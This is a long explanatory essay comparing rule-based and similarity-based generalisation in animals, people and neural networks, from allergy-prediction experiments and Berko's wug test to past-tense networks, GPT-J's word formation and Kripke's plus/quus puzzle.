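Researchers can vary how many different tasks a neural network is trained on while keeping the total amount of training the same. Raventós and colleagues did this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), using small transformers, the type of network that language models are built on. Each task was a hidden list of weights, *w*. The network saw a series of examples, each pairing some numbers *x* with an answer *y* roughly equal to *w* · *x*, and had to predict the next answer. Its parameters did not change during the series, so it had to infer the task from the examples, an ability called in-context learning.

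The training examples came from *M* tasks, with weights *w*₁ to *w*_M. The best possible predictor for such examples estimates the hidden weights by averaging over those *M* lists, and it gives most weight to the lists that fit the examples so far:

ŵ = Σ w_m exp(−E_m / 2σ²) / Σ exp(−E_m / 2σ²).

Here E_m is the total squared error of the list w_m on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the answers. This predictor does badly on a task unlike any of the *M*, because its estimate is always a mixture of the old lists.

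With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's predictions on those tasks closely matched this predictor's, and it could solve new tasks only after training on many more. For a smaller version of the network, the threshold was about 2^11.5, or 2,900 tasks, above which it learned much as it would have from an unlimited number. Training always used 128 million series in total, so the network was trained on each task about 2 million times when there were 64 tasks and about 31,000 times when there were 4,096. More practice did not make up for a lack of variety, since training the smaller network four times as long made little difference to the pattern.

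Training favours a network that treats every problem as one of its 64 old ones, just as it favours a pigeon that remembers what to do with eight pictures. Raventós and colleagues found that the network could solve new tasks only because it departed from the best predictor for its training tasks. The six pigeons that went back to eight pictures showed the reverse, doing better on the old pictures and worse on new ones. The parallel is loose, because the network learned from its prediction errors, not from rewards, and its improvement had a threshold, while the pigeons improved steadily.

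## Tests where a rule and similarity predict opposite answers

When pigeons judged new pictures correctly, it was hard to rule out that they were relying on similarity to old ones. A correct answer to a new case is weak evidence that a rule was used if similarity would have produced the same answer.

*Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans* (Maes, De Filippo and colleagues, 2015) argues that much of the evidence for rules in animals has this problem. Baboons, for example, can tell a screen of identical items from a screen of mixed ones, but they may only be responding to how varied the screen looks. Rules about a single feature, such as colour, are also hard to identify. An animal that sorts every new object by colour may be following a rule, or it may be comparing the object's colour with the colours of objects it remembers.

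A better test uses new cases for which the rule and similarity give opposite answers.

### Foods that do the opposite together

Shanks and Darby (1998) used such cases in *Feature-based and rule-based generalization in human associative learning*. People played an allergist who had to predict whether a patient, Mr X, would react to his meals. He reacted to cheese and to garlic separately, but not to the two together. Milk and mushrooms were harmless separately but caused a reaction together. He also reacted to bananas and to eggs separately, and people had to predict whether he would react to bananas with eggs.

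A meal of bananas with eggs resembles two meals that gave him a reaction, so similarity suggests another reaction. But cheese and garlic, like milk and mushrooms, follow the rule that a pair of foods does the opposite of what each food does alone. By that rule, bananas with eggs should be harmless.

Psychologists write the cheese and garlic problem as A+, B+, AB−, with a letter for each food, a plus for a reaction and a minus for none. The milk and mushroom problem is C−, D−, CD+. The training included two complete problems of each kind and four incomplete ones, such as I+ and J+ without IJ. In the test, people judged the missing meals, called probes, without being told whether they were right. People had 18 kinds of meal to learn, but anyone who noticed the rule had to remember only one fact for each of the eight pairs of foods.

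### Adding up the strengths

Theories of association explain the training without a rule. In the best known of them, each food has a strength *V*, and the expected reaction to a meal is the sum of the strengths of everything in it. After each meal, every food in it changes by

ΔV = α(λ − ΣV),

where λ is 1 if Mr X reacts and 0 if he doesn't, and α is the learning rate. This works like the update for the Japanese characters, except that all the foods in a meal share one prediction error.

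Cheese and garlic each end up with a strength of 1. When Mr X first eats them together, the learner predicts 1 + 1 = 2 but nothing happens, so the error is −2. With a learning rate of 0.2, each strength drops by 0.4, to 0.6. The next meals of cheese alone and garlic alone push both strengths back towards 1, so the learner makes the same mistake with the pair again.

The problem has no solution as long as the foods are the only cues, because two strengths of 1 can't add up to 0. The usual remedy is to assume that a pair brings a cue of its own, called a configural cue, such as the particular taste of cheese with garlic. This cue also loses strength whenever the pair turns out to be harmless, and no other meal restores it. It stops changing when

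V(A) + V(B) + V(AB cue) = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

For milk and mushrooms, the sum is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. A learner can therefore solve both problems by association, as rats and pigeons do, so solving them is not evidence that the learner is using a rule.

Bananas and eggs also each have a strength of 1. Their configural cue has a strength of 0 because Mr X has never eaten them together. The theory therefore predicts 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, a stronger reaction than to either food alone.

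A defender of the theory might add a cue that all pairs share, since pairs of foods resemble one another. If this cue has strength *p*, the prediction becomes 2 + *p* for IJ and *p* for MN, whose foods are both harmless alone. The prediction for IJ is still 2 higher than for MN, whatever the value of *p*, whereas under the rule it should be lower. The design needs both kinds of problem because, if learners met only problems like A+, B+, AB−, a general expectation that pairs are harmless would produce the same answers as the rule.

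| Learned in training | New meal | Sum of strengths | Similarity predicts | Opposites rule predicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I+, J+ | IJ | 2 | Reaction | No reaction |
| M−, N− | MN | 0 | No reaction | Reaction |
| KL− | K or L | 0 | No reaction | Reaction |
| OP+ | O or P | About 0.33 | Reaction | No reaction |

(The last sum assumes that O, P and their configural cue share the strength of 1 equally.) A preference for answering "reaction" can't alone produce either pattern, because each requires both answers.

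### Who follows the rule

Shanks and Darby's participants tended to answer by the opposites rule if they had mastered the training meals, and by similarity if they were less accurate. People may start by remembering meals and discover the rule once they know the meals well. Or some people may discover the rule early, which makes the training meals easy to get right.

Wills, Graham and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of Concurrent Load on Feature- and Rule-based Generalization*, separated accuracy from rule use by giving some people a second task. On each trial, these people heard six digits, judged the meal, then saw one of the digits and had to type the one that had followed it. Everyone trained until they judged at least 32 of the 36 meals in a block correctly or had completed eight blocks. Of 32 students, 22 reached this standard. Among those 22, the two groups were about equally accurate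 in their last block (94% with the digit task and 93% without).

On the new meals, the students who didn't have to remember digits averaged 0.65 on a scale from −1 (pure similarity) to +1 (pure rule), while those who did averaged −0.33. The negative average was not reliably below zero in such a small group. In a larger experiment with 148 students, the averages were 0.26 without digits and −0.22 with them, and the negative average was reliably below zero. That experiment also varied when students had to remember the digits. Remembering them during training shifted answers toward similarity, but remembering them during the test had no detectable effect.

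The two groups had seen the same kinds of meal with the same feedback and could reproduce what they had learned about equally well, so the feedback does not explain why they extended it in opposite directions. People needed spare attention to learn the rule, probably to think of possible rules and check them against the next few meals, but applying a rule took little effort once they had it. However, the groups were not perfectly matched. In the first experiment, people with the digits needed about seven blocks to reach the standard, while the others needed about four. Seven of the 16 people with digits never reached it, compared with three of the other 16.

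If finding the rule takes working memory, people with more of it should find the rule more often. In *Working Memory Capacity and Generalization in Predictive Learning*, Wills, Barrasin and McLaren (2011) gave 42 adults a memory test and compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter. The top quarter judged new pairs by the rule and the bottom quarter by similarity. But the bottom quarter had also learned the training meals much less well, so they may have had less chance to notice any rule. In *Fluid Abilities and Rule Learning*, Baetu, Burns and colleagues (2018) did not replicate the working memory effect, but students who scored higher on reasoning tests were modestly more likely to follow the rule.

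Baetu and colleagues also cast doubt on another possible sign of a rule, that people who solve one set of opposites problems learn a second set faster, with better reasoners gaining more. Better reasoners also gained more from practice on problems such as AB+, CD+, AD−, CB−, which had no simple rule to carry over. They may have learned to treat each pair as a unit.

Many people follow the rule only some of the time, though, so they don't divide neatly into two types. In *Individual Difference Factors in the Learning and Transfer of Patterning Discriminations*, Maes, Vanderoost and colleagues (2017) trained 60 people until each gave at least 32 correct answers out of 36 (89%). In the test, 37 of them followed the rule more than half the time, but only eight followed it every time, and only four never did. Accuracy had jumped from 77% in the next-to-last training block to 93% in the last, which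 the researchers took as a tentative sign that learners had suddenly grasped something. However, training stopped as soon as a person reached 89%, so the last block was bound to be better than the one before it. The jump was also about as large among people who did not follow the rule in the test.

Part of this inconsistency may come from people switching between strategies. In *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, one group could use their rule on only some of the test trials. They answered as the rule predicts if it had applied on the previous trial, but otherwise produced the pattern that psychologists expect from similarity. Their ratings of how typical the items were did not shift in the same way, so the change was probably in their readiness to use the rule.

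Telling people the rule may not make them use it either. In *The Neural Correlates of Similarity- and Rule-based Generalization*, Milton, Bealing and colleagues gave 62 people the allergy task in a brain scanner. Beforehand, they explained the opposites rule to 29 people and asked the other 33 to rely on intuition. The instructions made no significant difference to which strategy people used. Milton and colleagues suggest this may be because people heard the instructions outside the scanner and did the task inside it. Both strategies activated many of the same brain regions, and only exploratory analyses found differences, such as more activity in the right middle frontal cortex among those who followed the rule.

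### Could association still explain it?

People can give the answers that the opposites rule predicts without using the rule. Wills and colleagues describe another explanation, suggested by the psychologist Dickinson. Cheese with garlic creates an expectation of 2, which no single food does, so a learner might come to treat an unusually strong expectation as a sign that there will be no reaction. Bananas with eggs also create an expectation of 2, so such a learner would correctly predict no reaction without any idea of opposites.

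This explains IJ but doesn't easily explain MN. The expectation is 0 both for a pair of harmless foods and for milk alone, which really is harmless. A network model by Verguts and Fias can account for people's answers to new pairs but not to new single foods. Any such theory must also explain why remembering digits during training, but not during the test, reverses people's answers. The opposites rule is therefore the better explanation for now, though a more elaborate theory of association might explain the results equally well.

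### The same problem for rats and pigeons

Maes, De Filippo and colleagues gave rats and pigeons problems with the same structure, and ran a matching version of each experiment with people.

The 24 rats were thirsty and could press a lever for water during some 30-second signals but not others. The signals included a buzzer, a clicker and a flashing light. For 27 days, A and B each meant water alone but not together, while C and D meant water only together. Over the next nine days, training also included two new signals, E and F, each of which meant water for 12 of the rats and no water for the other 12. Then all the rats received E and F together for the first time, without water.

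The rats that had earned water during E and F separately pressed about 34 times more in those 30 seconds than the other rats did. If they had learned the opposites rule, they would hardly have pressed. The researchers counted a rat as following the rule if its pressing moved at least one standard deviation in the direction the rule predicts. None of the 24 rats met this criterion.

The rats seem to have used the signals, rather than pressing a few times during each one and carrying on only if water came. They needed about four presses on average to get water, but by the end of the first stage they were pressing less than twice during the signals that brought none. They also pressed a great deal in the test, when no water came. The results are harder to interpret for the rats that had never earned water during E or F. These rats pressed little when the two signals came together, as similarity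 predicts, but they would have done the same if they had learned nothing about E and F. Their pressing had declined when these signals were introduced, which suggests that they had learned something.

In the human version, 48 volunteers pressed a space bar for gold coins while they heard sounds or saw coloured squares. Every twentieth press cost a coin, so constant pressing did not pay. By the same criterion, 26 of the 48 followed the rule, even though they too had been given only one complete problem of each kind. The group as a whole still tended to respond by similarity.

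The pigeons' signals were Chinese characters on a screen, and the birds responded by pecking left or right. A bird that had to peck left for A or B alone and right for the two together then had to do the opposite with C and D. All seven pigeons got less than half of the trials right in their first session with C and D. They had apparently learned something like "more on the screen, peck right", which now gave the wrong answer. People, by contrast, found the second problem easier than the first, and all 25 who finished the experiment mastered it within a single block.

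One pigeon died during the study. The other six trained on four incomplete problems and then met the missing items.

| Learners | Answers to familiar items | Followed the opposites rule on new items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rats | Pressed mainly when water was available | 0 of 24 |
| People, rat version | Pressed mainly when coins were available | 26 of 48 |
| Pigeons | 63–81% correct | 0 of 6 |
| People, pigeon version | 48–100% correct | 16 of 25 |

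The pigeons pecked as the rule required on only 6% to 38% of the new items. Guessing would have matched the rule about half the time, so these scores show that the birds were going by similarity. Pecking as the rule required still earned grain during this test, which should have raised the scores if it had any effect.

Only one pigeon reached the 80% training standard before the test, and people with low training accuracy tend to respond by similarity. Maes and colleagues therefore let people in the pigeon version take the test once they reached 75%, about the pigeons' average, and most still followed the rule. Slow learning does not seem to explain the difference between pigeons and people either, since people who needed more training in this version were not significantly less likely to follow the rule.

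Rats and pigeons may still be able to learn such a rule. Each animal had seen one complete problem of each kind, and pigeons that trained on too few pictures also failed to judge new ones as the same or different. People, by contrast, have years of practice with the idea of opposites. Rats have also applied simple rules about sequences to new stimuli, though those rules may be easier. And people who have to remember six digits answer much as the pigeons did, so the difference may be in how much a learner can hold in mind at once.

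### Three corners of a square

In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) designed a test for neural networks that sets a rule about one feature against similarity on all features. Suppose green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", whatever their shape. A learner sees a green diamond labelled dax, and a purple diamond and a purple circle both labelled fep. It must then label a green circle.

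Colour alone accounts for all three examples, so a learner that looks for the simplest rule will answer dax. The green circle shares its colour with the dax and its shape with one of the feps, so a learner that compares it with the examples has little reason to prefer either name. Dasgupta and colleagues call this arrangement partial exposure, because the learner has seen circles but only purple ones.

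An exemplar model makes the comparison precise. It stores every training example and labels a new case according to its similarity to all of them. (Researchers have also used such models to predict the endings of made-up words.) In a simple version, the similarity between a new case *x* and a stored example *e* is

s(x, e) = exp(−c Σ w_k d_k),

where d_k is 0 if the two match on feature *k* and 1 if they don't, w_k is the attention the model gives to that feature, and c sets how quickly similarity falls. The probability of answering dax is the similarity of *x* to all the stored daxes as a share of its similarity to everything stored:

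P(dax | x) = Σ_dax s(x, e) / Σ_all s(x, e).

Suppose each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2, and dax and fep are equally common in training, so the green diamond appears twice under partial exposure. The green circle has a similarity of 0.2 to the green diamond, 0.2 to the purple circle and 0.04 to the purple diamond. The model gives dax a probability of 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.04), or about 0.63. If each example appeared once, the probability would be about 0.45.

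Dasgupta and colleagues compare partial exposure with two other sets of examples, which they call zero shot and cue conflict. In zero shot, the learner has never seen a circle. In cue conflict, colour and shape predict the name equally well, so the learner's answer shows which it finds easier to use.

| Training examples | Model attends to colour and shape | Model ignores shape |
| --- | --- | --- |
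| Cue conflict: green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Zero shot: green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Partial exposure: green diamond twice (dax), purple diamond and purple circle (fep) | 0.63 | 0.83 |

The test measures reliance on examples as accuracy after zero-shot training minus accuracy after partial exposure. A learner that uses the colour rule should score zero, because the purple circle gives it no reason to change its answer. The exemplar model scores 0.20 when it attends to both features, if we treat its probabilities as accuracies.

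But the exemplar model, which contains only stored examples, also scores zero when it ignores shape. "Rule-based" in this test therefore means only that the learner uses few features, which doesn't require an internal rule. Maes and colleagues raised this problem of attention for rules about a single feature. It doesn't affect the allergy task, where a person must consider both foods whether she follows the rule or goes by similarity.

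### When more examples made networks worse

Dasgupta and colleagues trained a small network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, with the word "film" in the role of shape. When no training review contained the word, the network correctly classified 84% of the held-out reviews, all of which contained it. They then added training reviews that contained "film", all with the opposite sentiment to the held-out ones. Accuracy on the held-out reviews fell to 30%. The added reviews fitted what the network had already learned about sentiment, so it could have kept classifying reviews as before. Similarity alone would not have lowered its accuracy so far below 50%. The network also learned the word more easily than the sentiment, as shown by its 20% accuracy under cue conflict.

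Image networks behaved similarly with photographs of celebrities. One network was trained to classify faces as male or not, then tested on blond men, who had been left out of its training. It classified about 60% of them correctly when its training included blond women, and about 75% when the researchers removed the blond women. Across several pairs of features, networks relied on examples even when neither feature was easier to learn. The overall correlation between the features could not explain the drop in accuracy, since other mixtures of training images with the same correlation did not cause it.

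Although more varied training helped the pigeons judge new pictures, it hurt these networks because the added variety left out exactly the combination that the test used. In CoinRun, by contrast, the few levels with a randomly placed coin supplied the missing combination, and the agents improved.

### Examples in training and examples in the prompt

A language model can learn from examples in its training data or from examples in its prompt, the text it receives when someone uses it. Learning from the prompt is called in-context learning. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) used the partial exposure test on both kinds of learning in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*.

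Chan and colleagues began with small transformers and artificial stimuli, each a string of numbers whose two halves served as the two features. When the three kinds of example were in the training data, the networks labelled the missing combination entirely by the rule. To test what happens when the examples are in the prompt instead, the researchers first taught networks to learn new labels from a prompt, using problems solvable equally well by rule or by similarity. They then put the three kinds of example in the prompt. These networks chose each of the two competing labels about equally often, as a learner that compares examples would.

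The first result seems to conflict with the results for film reviews and celebrity faces, where networks learned from training data and still relied on examples. The difference in stimuli may explain this conflict. Chan and colleagues supplied the two features as separate halves, neither easier to use than the other, so a network could learn to ignore one half. A network trained on film reviews has to learn what the features are, and a single word is much easier to detect than an opinion.

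Chan and colleagues then tested language models trained on ordinary text, using prompts with colour words, shape words and invented labels. They did not test the models with examples in the training data, because that would have required retraining. A model with 70 billion parameters tended to classify by the feature that predicted the label, and did so more than in a control condition where both features predicted it equally well. It was therefore partly rule-based, unlike the small transformers. The tendency was weaker in a model with 7 billion parameters, and a model with 1 billion relied almost entirely on similarity.

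All these networks date from 2022 or earlier, and language models have since become far more capable. If the trend continued, current models should follow rules in the prompt more consistently, but three sizes of model on one task are weak evidence for that prediction. Size alone may not explain the trend. The small transformers did not become more rule-based when they were made larger, but they did when they were trained on prompts that only the rule could solve. Chan and colleagues suggest that ordinary language provides similar training, because so much of it combines familiar words in new ways, and that only the larger models pick this up.

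## Inflecting made-up words

In everyday speech, people often have to extend a pattern, such as the plural "-s", to a word they have only just met. Berko (1958), in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, tested whether young children could do this. She showed each child a picture of a bird-like animal and called it a "wug". Then she showed two of them and left the child to finish the sentence "There are two …". The children had never heard the word before, so nobody could have rewarded them for its plural.

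Berko used 27 picture cards, mostly with made-up nouns and verbs, and counted an answer as correct if it matched what adults said. Most of the children were first-graders between five and a half and seven, and the rest were preschoolers of four or five. The English plural ending is pronounced as "s" in "hops", "z" in "bids" and an extra syllable in "glasses", though the spelling partly hides the difference. The past tense ending is likewise pronounced as "t" in "stopped", "d" in "climbed" and an extra syllable in "melted".

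| Ending | Made-up words (children correct) | Real word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plural, "z" | wugs 91%, luns 86%, tors 85%, kras 79% | |
| Plural, "s" | heafs 82% | |
| Plural, extra syllable | tasses 36%, gutches 36%, kazhes 31%, nizzes 28% | glasses 91% |
| Past, "d" | binged 78%, glinged 77%, spowed 52% | |
| Past, "t" | ricked 73% | |
| Past, extra syllable | motted 33%, bodded 31% | melted 73% |
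| "-ing" | zibbing 90% | |

Nearly all the children could say "glasses", but only 36% gave "tasses" as the plural of "tass". Most of the others confidently said "one tass, two tass". Berko concluded that the children had a different rule from adults, in which a word ending in a sound like "s" or "z" was already plural. Because this rule explains both their mistakes and their correct answers, the pattern of answers is better evidence for an internal rule than "wugs" alone, which a child could have produced by rhyming with "bugs".

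Rhyming with "glass" should have helped children form the plural of "tass" too, but "tass" also sounds like a finished plural, and that resemblance might have led them to leave it unchanged. The children also can't have had a single rule about sounds, because they did not add the same extra syllable equally often where it was needed. 48% added it for the verb ("he nazzes"), 49% for the possessive ("the niz's hat") and only 28% for the plural ("two nizzes").

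Adults used regular endings less often than the children did. Three quarters of them gave "glang" or "glung" as the past tense of "gling", apparently by analogy with "sang" and "clung". Of 86 children, one said "glang" and two said "glanged". More experience of English seems to have made people more likely to inflect a new verb like the verbs it rhymes with.

### What parents correct

If children learned these endings through reinforcement, somebody must have rewarded the right ones. Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon looked for such rewards in recorded conversations between young children and their parents. Their 1970 study found not "even a shred of evidence" that parents' approval depended on the child's grammar. Parents mostly responded to whether the child had the facts right. When a girl said "He a girl" about her mother, her mother answered "That's right". A boy who named the wrong day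 for a television programme met with disapproval, although his sentence was grammatical. Seedhouse, a linguist, traces the view that children get no explicit correction of their grammar to this study.

Brown and Hanlon also checked whether parents understood well-formed questions better than badly formed ones, since being understood might itself be a reward. They found no sign of this either, so a child who asks for "two biscuit" is presumably as likely to get two as a child who uses the correct plural.

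Brown and Hanlon looked only at the parent's first response, and one of their analyses covered only explicit approval and disapproval. Critics replied that this left out subtler cues. Mothers of two-year-olds, for example, are more likely to repeat an ungrammatical sentence than a grammatical one, and they often correct the mistake when they do. A father who answers "He goed home" with "Yes, he went home" approves of what the child said and also supplies the correct form.

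It is harder to establish whether children use such cues. One boy in Berko's study said that a bell "ringed". When the experimenter told him he meant "rang", he replied that this was what he had said, and repeated "ringed".

A behaviourist can still argue that children find it rewarding to sound like their parents, just as Baer and Sherman thought that matching a model's movements became rewarding for children. This argument doesn't require praise, but it comes close to stretching the term "reinforcement" in the way Chomsky criticised. It also can't directly explain a new plural, because the child has never heard an adult say "wugs" and has nothing to match. So children learn to inflect new words with little reinforcement of grammar as such, though they hear many plurals and past tenses every day.

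### A network with no written rule

Children who have correctly said "went" often start saying "goed" as well, and take years to stop. Linguists took this as a sign that they had learned the rule for regular verbs and were overapplying it. Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, agreed that a rule describes what these children do but doubted that one is stored in their minds. They compared the rule to the pattern of a honeycomb, whose cells are regular because balls of wax press against one another, without any description of their shape stored in the wax.

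To show that this could work for language, they trained a small network on pairs such as "look" and "looked". One set of units represented features of the sounds in the verb, and another set represented features of the sounds in its past tense. Every input unit had a connection to every output unit. The probability that output unit *i* came on was

P(i on) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Σ a_j w_ij − θ_i) / T)),

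where a_j is 1 if input unit *j* is on and 0 if it is off, w_ij is the strength of the connection between them, θ_i is the output unit's threshold and T sets how random its behaviour is.

All the connections started at zero. After each verb, the training procedure compared the output with the correct past tense. If an output unit was off when it should have been on, the procedure slightly strengthened its connections from the active inputs and lowered its threshold. If a unit was on when it should have been off, the procedure did the reverse. Verbs that sound alike share input units, so training on one also changed the network's output for the others.

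The network first learned ten common verbs, most of them irregular, and then about 400 more, most of them regular. Like children, it began to regularise irregular verbs it had previously got right, and then gradually recovered. Rumelhart and McClelland then tested it on 86 verbs that were not in its training, of which 72 were regular. They counted a form as one of the network's answers if its strength was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a verb could have several answers or none.

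| New verb | Network's answers |
| --- | --- |
| weep | weeped, wept |
| cling | clinged, clung |
| sip | sipped, sepped |
| slip | slept |
| step | stepted |
| mail | mailed, membled |
| tour | toured, toureder |
| jump | None |

The right form was among the answers for 60 of the 72 regular verbs. Some of the mistakes were reasonable. "Slept" for "slip" follows the pattern of "sleep" and "slept", much as Berko's adults followed "sang" when they said "glang". Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that children aren't perfect either, since those in Berko's study gave the regular past tense of her made-up verbs only about half the time.

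### A rule for "walked" and a memory for "went"

Pinker and Prince (1988), in *On Language and Connectionism*, examined the same answers and judged that the network had seriously failed on 20 of the 72 regular verbs, or 28%. Part of the disagreement is about how to count. They counted "mail" as a failure because the network's answers included "membled" as well as "mailed". Even if one correct answer is enough, the network still failed on 12 verbs, including "jump", which an English-speaking adult could almost certainly inflect.

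They blamed the network's design, which represented only particular sounds and had no way to represent "any verb, whatever it sounds like". If a new verb shared too few features with the training verbs, or shared them with verbs that formed their past tenses in different ways, no answer became strong enough for the network to produce. The network could also learn patterns found in no human language, such as adding "t" to words that begin with "b". They thought its explanation of the "goed" stage was wrong, because the network's version of that stage depended on suddenly adding hundreds of regular verbs to the training.

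Pinker and Prince proposed two mechanisms instead. Speakers form regular past tenses by a rule that adds "d" to any verb, and general habits of pronunciation then turn the "d" into a "t" or add a vowel where necessary. Speakers memorise irregular past tenses. Irregular verbs come in families such as "cling", "sling" and "string" because the ones that resembled one another were easier to remember and so survived.

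On this account, resemblance to known verbs should matter for irregular endings but not for regular ones. Adults fit this prediction fairly well. They readily accept "splung" as the past tense of "spling", which sounds like "cling", but not "nust" as the past tense of "nist". They add the regular ending to "ploamph", which sounds like no ordinary English verb, as reliably as to "plip". In the 1986 network, however, the use of both kinds of ending varied strongly with resemblance.

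These failures count against this particular network more than against networks in general. Pinker and Prince allowed that some networks might carry out rules, as a computer's circuits carry out a program. The division between rule and memory also has a weakness, because memorisation alone does not explain why so many irregular forms are nearly regular. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) describe the past tense as "quasiregular", because irregular verbs depart from the main pattern to different degrees. "Went" has little in common with "go", but "kept" retains most of "keep" and ends in the same "t" sound as "stopped".

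Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, used an encoder-decoder, which takes in the verb as a sequence and then produces the past tense piece by piece. They report that such networks avoid most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms of earlier networks without simplifying the task.

*Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) compares networks with 107 Spanish speakers who saw two forms of each of 15 invented verbs and had to produce a third. The networks learned an irregular pattern in real Spanish verbs, but none extended it to the invented verbs as the speakers did.

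### "-ity" or "-ness"?

Large language models make few mistakes like "membled", so studying their errors reveals less about how they work. *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) instead looked for words for which a rule and an analogy would produce different forms. English turns adjectives into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness". Adjectives in "-able" nearly always take "-ity", as in "availability", and those in "-ish" take "-ness", as in "selfishness". Adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" vary, so English has both "sensitivity" and "effectiveness".

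The researchers invented 50 adjectives with each of these four endings, such as "tegornable", "friquish", "cormasive" and "momogorous". They chose GPT-J, an older language model with six billion parameters, because its training text is public, so they could check that none of the invented words occurred in it. They then fitted two simpler models to the relevant words in the same text. One extracts rules and applies the most reliable rule that fits the new word. The other is an exemplar model like the one in the dax and fep example, with words as its stored examples. They fitted one version of each simpler model counting every distinct word once, and another counting every occurrence, which gave common words more influence.

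| Adjective ending | Rules, words counted once | Rules, every occurrence | Exemplars, words counted once | Exemplars, every occurrence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The percentages show how often each model chose the same noun as GPT-J. For "-able" and "-ish" all four are identical, because every stored word that resembles "friquish" takes "-ness", and any rule drawn from those words would also add "-ness". Much of the earlier evidence for rules in language models came from similarly regular patterns, such as subject-verb agreement, where a learner that uses only analogy would also appear to follow rules.

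For the variable endings, the exemplar model that counted every occurrence fitted GPT-J's choices best. For example, the most reliable rule for the invented word "pepulative" adds "-ity" after "-tive". But "pepulative" sounds very like "manipulative", and the training text contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26 times. Counting each of these two words once gives both endings equal support, while counting every occurrence gives "-ness" 98% of the support. GPT-J also chose "-ness".

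The margins are small, though. For "-ive", the better rule model was only 2.6 percentage points behind, which was not statistically significant. For "-ous", the exemplar model was significantly better than all the others but still disagreed with GPT-J on about three words in ten. The exemplar model that counted each word once did worse than both rule models, so word frequency seems to matter at least as much as whether the model stores words or rules.

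Hofmann and colleagues' second test used real adjectives for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the training text. They measured how much more probability GPT-J assigned to that noun than to the missing one. They reasoned that if a rule produces "selfishness", the word's frequency should make no difference. But the margin was larger for common nouns than for rare ones with all ten adjective endings they tested, including the most regular. The effect of frequency was largest where "-ity" and "-ness" compete most, as an exemplar model predicts.

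The researchers conclude that GPT-J uses no rules for any of these endings. This is convincing for the variable endings but goes a little too far for the regular ones. GPT-J might have memorised the common nouns and still apply a rule to new adjectives in "-ish". Such a model would be more confident about the memorised nouns, and it would give the same answers for "friquish" as a model without rules.

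People seem to use analogy here too, but they apparently treat a word such as "manipulativeness" as one example, however often they have read it. When 22 English speakers chose between the nouns, the exemplar model that counted each word once came closest to their choices. It matched the majority choice on 76% of the "-ive" words, compared with 63% for GPT-J and 44% for the newer GPT-4. Both language models are old, and the result may not hold for current ones.

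### Choosing between "a" and "an"

No direct replication of this comparison seems to have appeared by late 2026. Researchers found in 2023 that language models asked to inflect an invented word sometimes give the inflected form of a common real word instead, which fits Hofmann and colleagues' finding that frequent words have too much influence. *MORFES* (2026), a related test of inflection in modern Greek, takes precautions against this error.

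Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, found something more like a rule inside three small language models. English has "an" before a vowel sound and "a" before a consonant sound, whatever the spelling, so people say "an hour" but "a university". A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Kim and Lee looked for a direction in these numbers that separates words that take "an" from words that take "a", using only words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana". The direction also correctly sorted nearly all the words whose spelling and sound disagree, including all 41 in one model.

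They next ran a version of the wug test in which they invented the embedding itself. They generated 500 random embeddings, *z*, that statistically resembled those of real words. From each they removed whatever lay along the direction *d*, and put back an amount *α* of their own choosing:

z(α) = z − (z · d)d + αd.

The models then had to translate a Chinese sentence containing the invented word into English. As *α* moved from the value typical of consonants to that typical of vowels, all three models switched from favouring "a" to favouring "an". They can't have memorised an article for an invented word, and only the word's position along one direction changed.

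Kim and Lee call this rule-like behaviour and do not claim that the models apply a symbolic rule. An exemplar model that used only the first sound of a word would behave the same way. Still, the models have a mechanism that selects an article for a new word using one relevant property, which is close to what an internal rule would have to do. Kim and Lee found similar effects in Korean, Turkish, Italian and French, but not when they asked the models directly how words sound. Like most English speakers, the models seem able to choose the right article without explicitly judging how the word sounds.

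## Addition and the rules that fit a finite set of sums

In a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, the American philosopher Saul Kripke used addition to argue that a person's past answers can never show which rule she has been following. Addition looks like an easy rule to test for because a problem such as 68 + 57 has only one right answer, whereas English speakers can reasonably disagree about the noun formed from "pepulative".

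### Plus and quus

Suppose a pupil has only ever added numbers below 57. Her teacher asks for 68 + 57, and she says 125. A sceptic then tells her that if she wants to go on as before, she should say 5. He suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, which Kripke called "quus". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* defines it roughly like this:

x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57

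x ⊕ y = 5 otherwise

For 20 and 30, plus and quus both give 50. For 68 and 57, plus gives 125, but quus gives 5 because at least one of the numbers is 57 or more. The pupil could have worked through all 3,249 sums of two numbers from 0 to 56, and every correct answer would have fit both rules. If her teacher praised each one, the praise reinforced quus as often as plus.

Her reinforcement history therefore fits both plus and quus. Praise for answering 125 would rule out this version of quus, but not one that starts to differ from plus at 69. In CoinRun, moving the coin was enough to distinguish two rules, but no finite number of tests can rule out every alternative to plus.

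Kripke admitted that the sceptic's suggestion is wild, but asked what fact about the pupil makes it false. The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 add up to 125 and that the pupil remembers her past sums perfectly. He doubts only that any fact about her made "plus" stand for addition.

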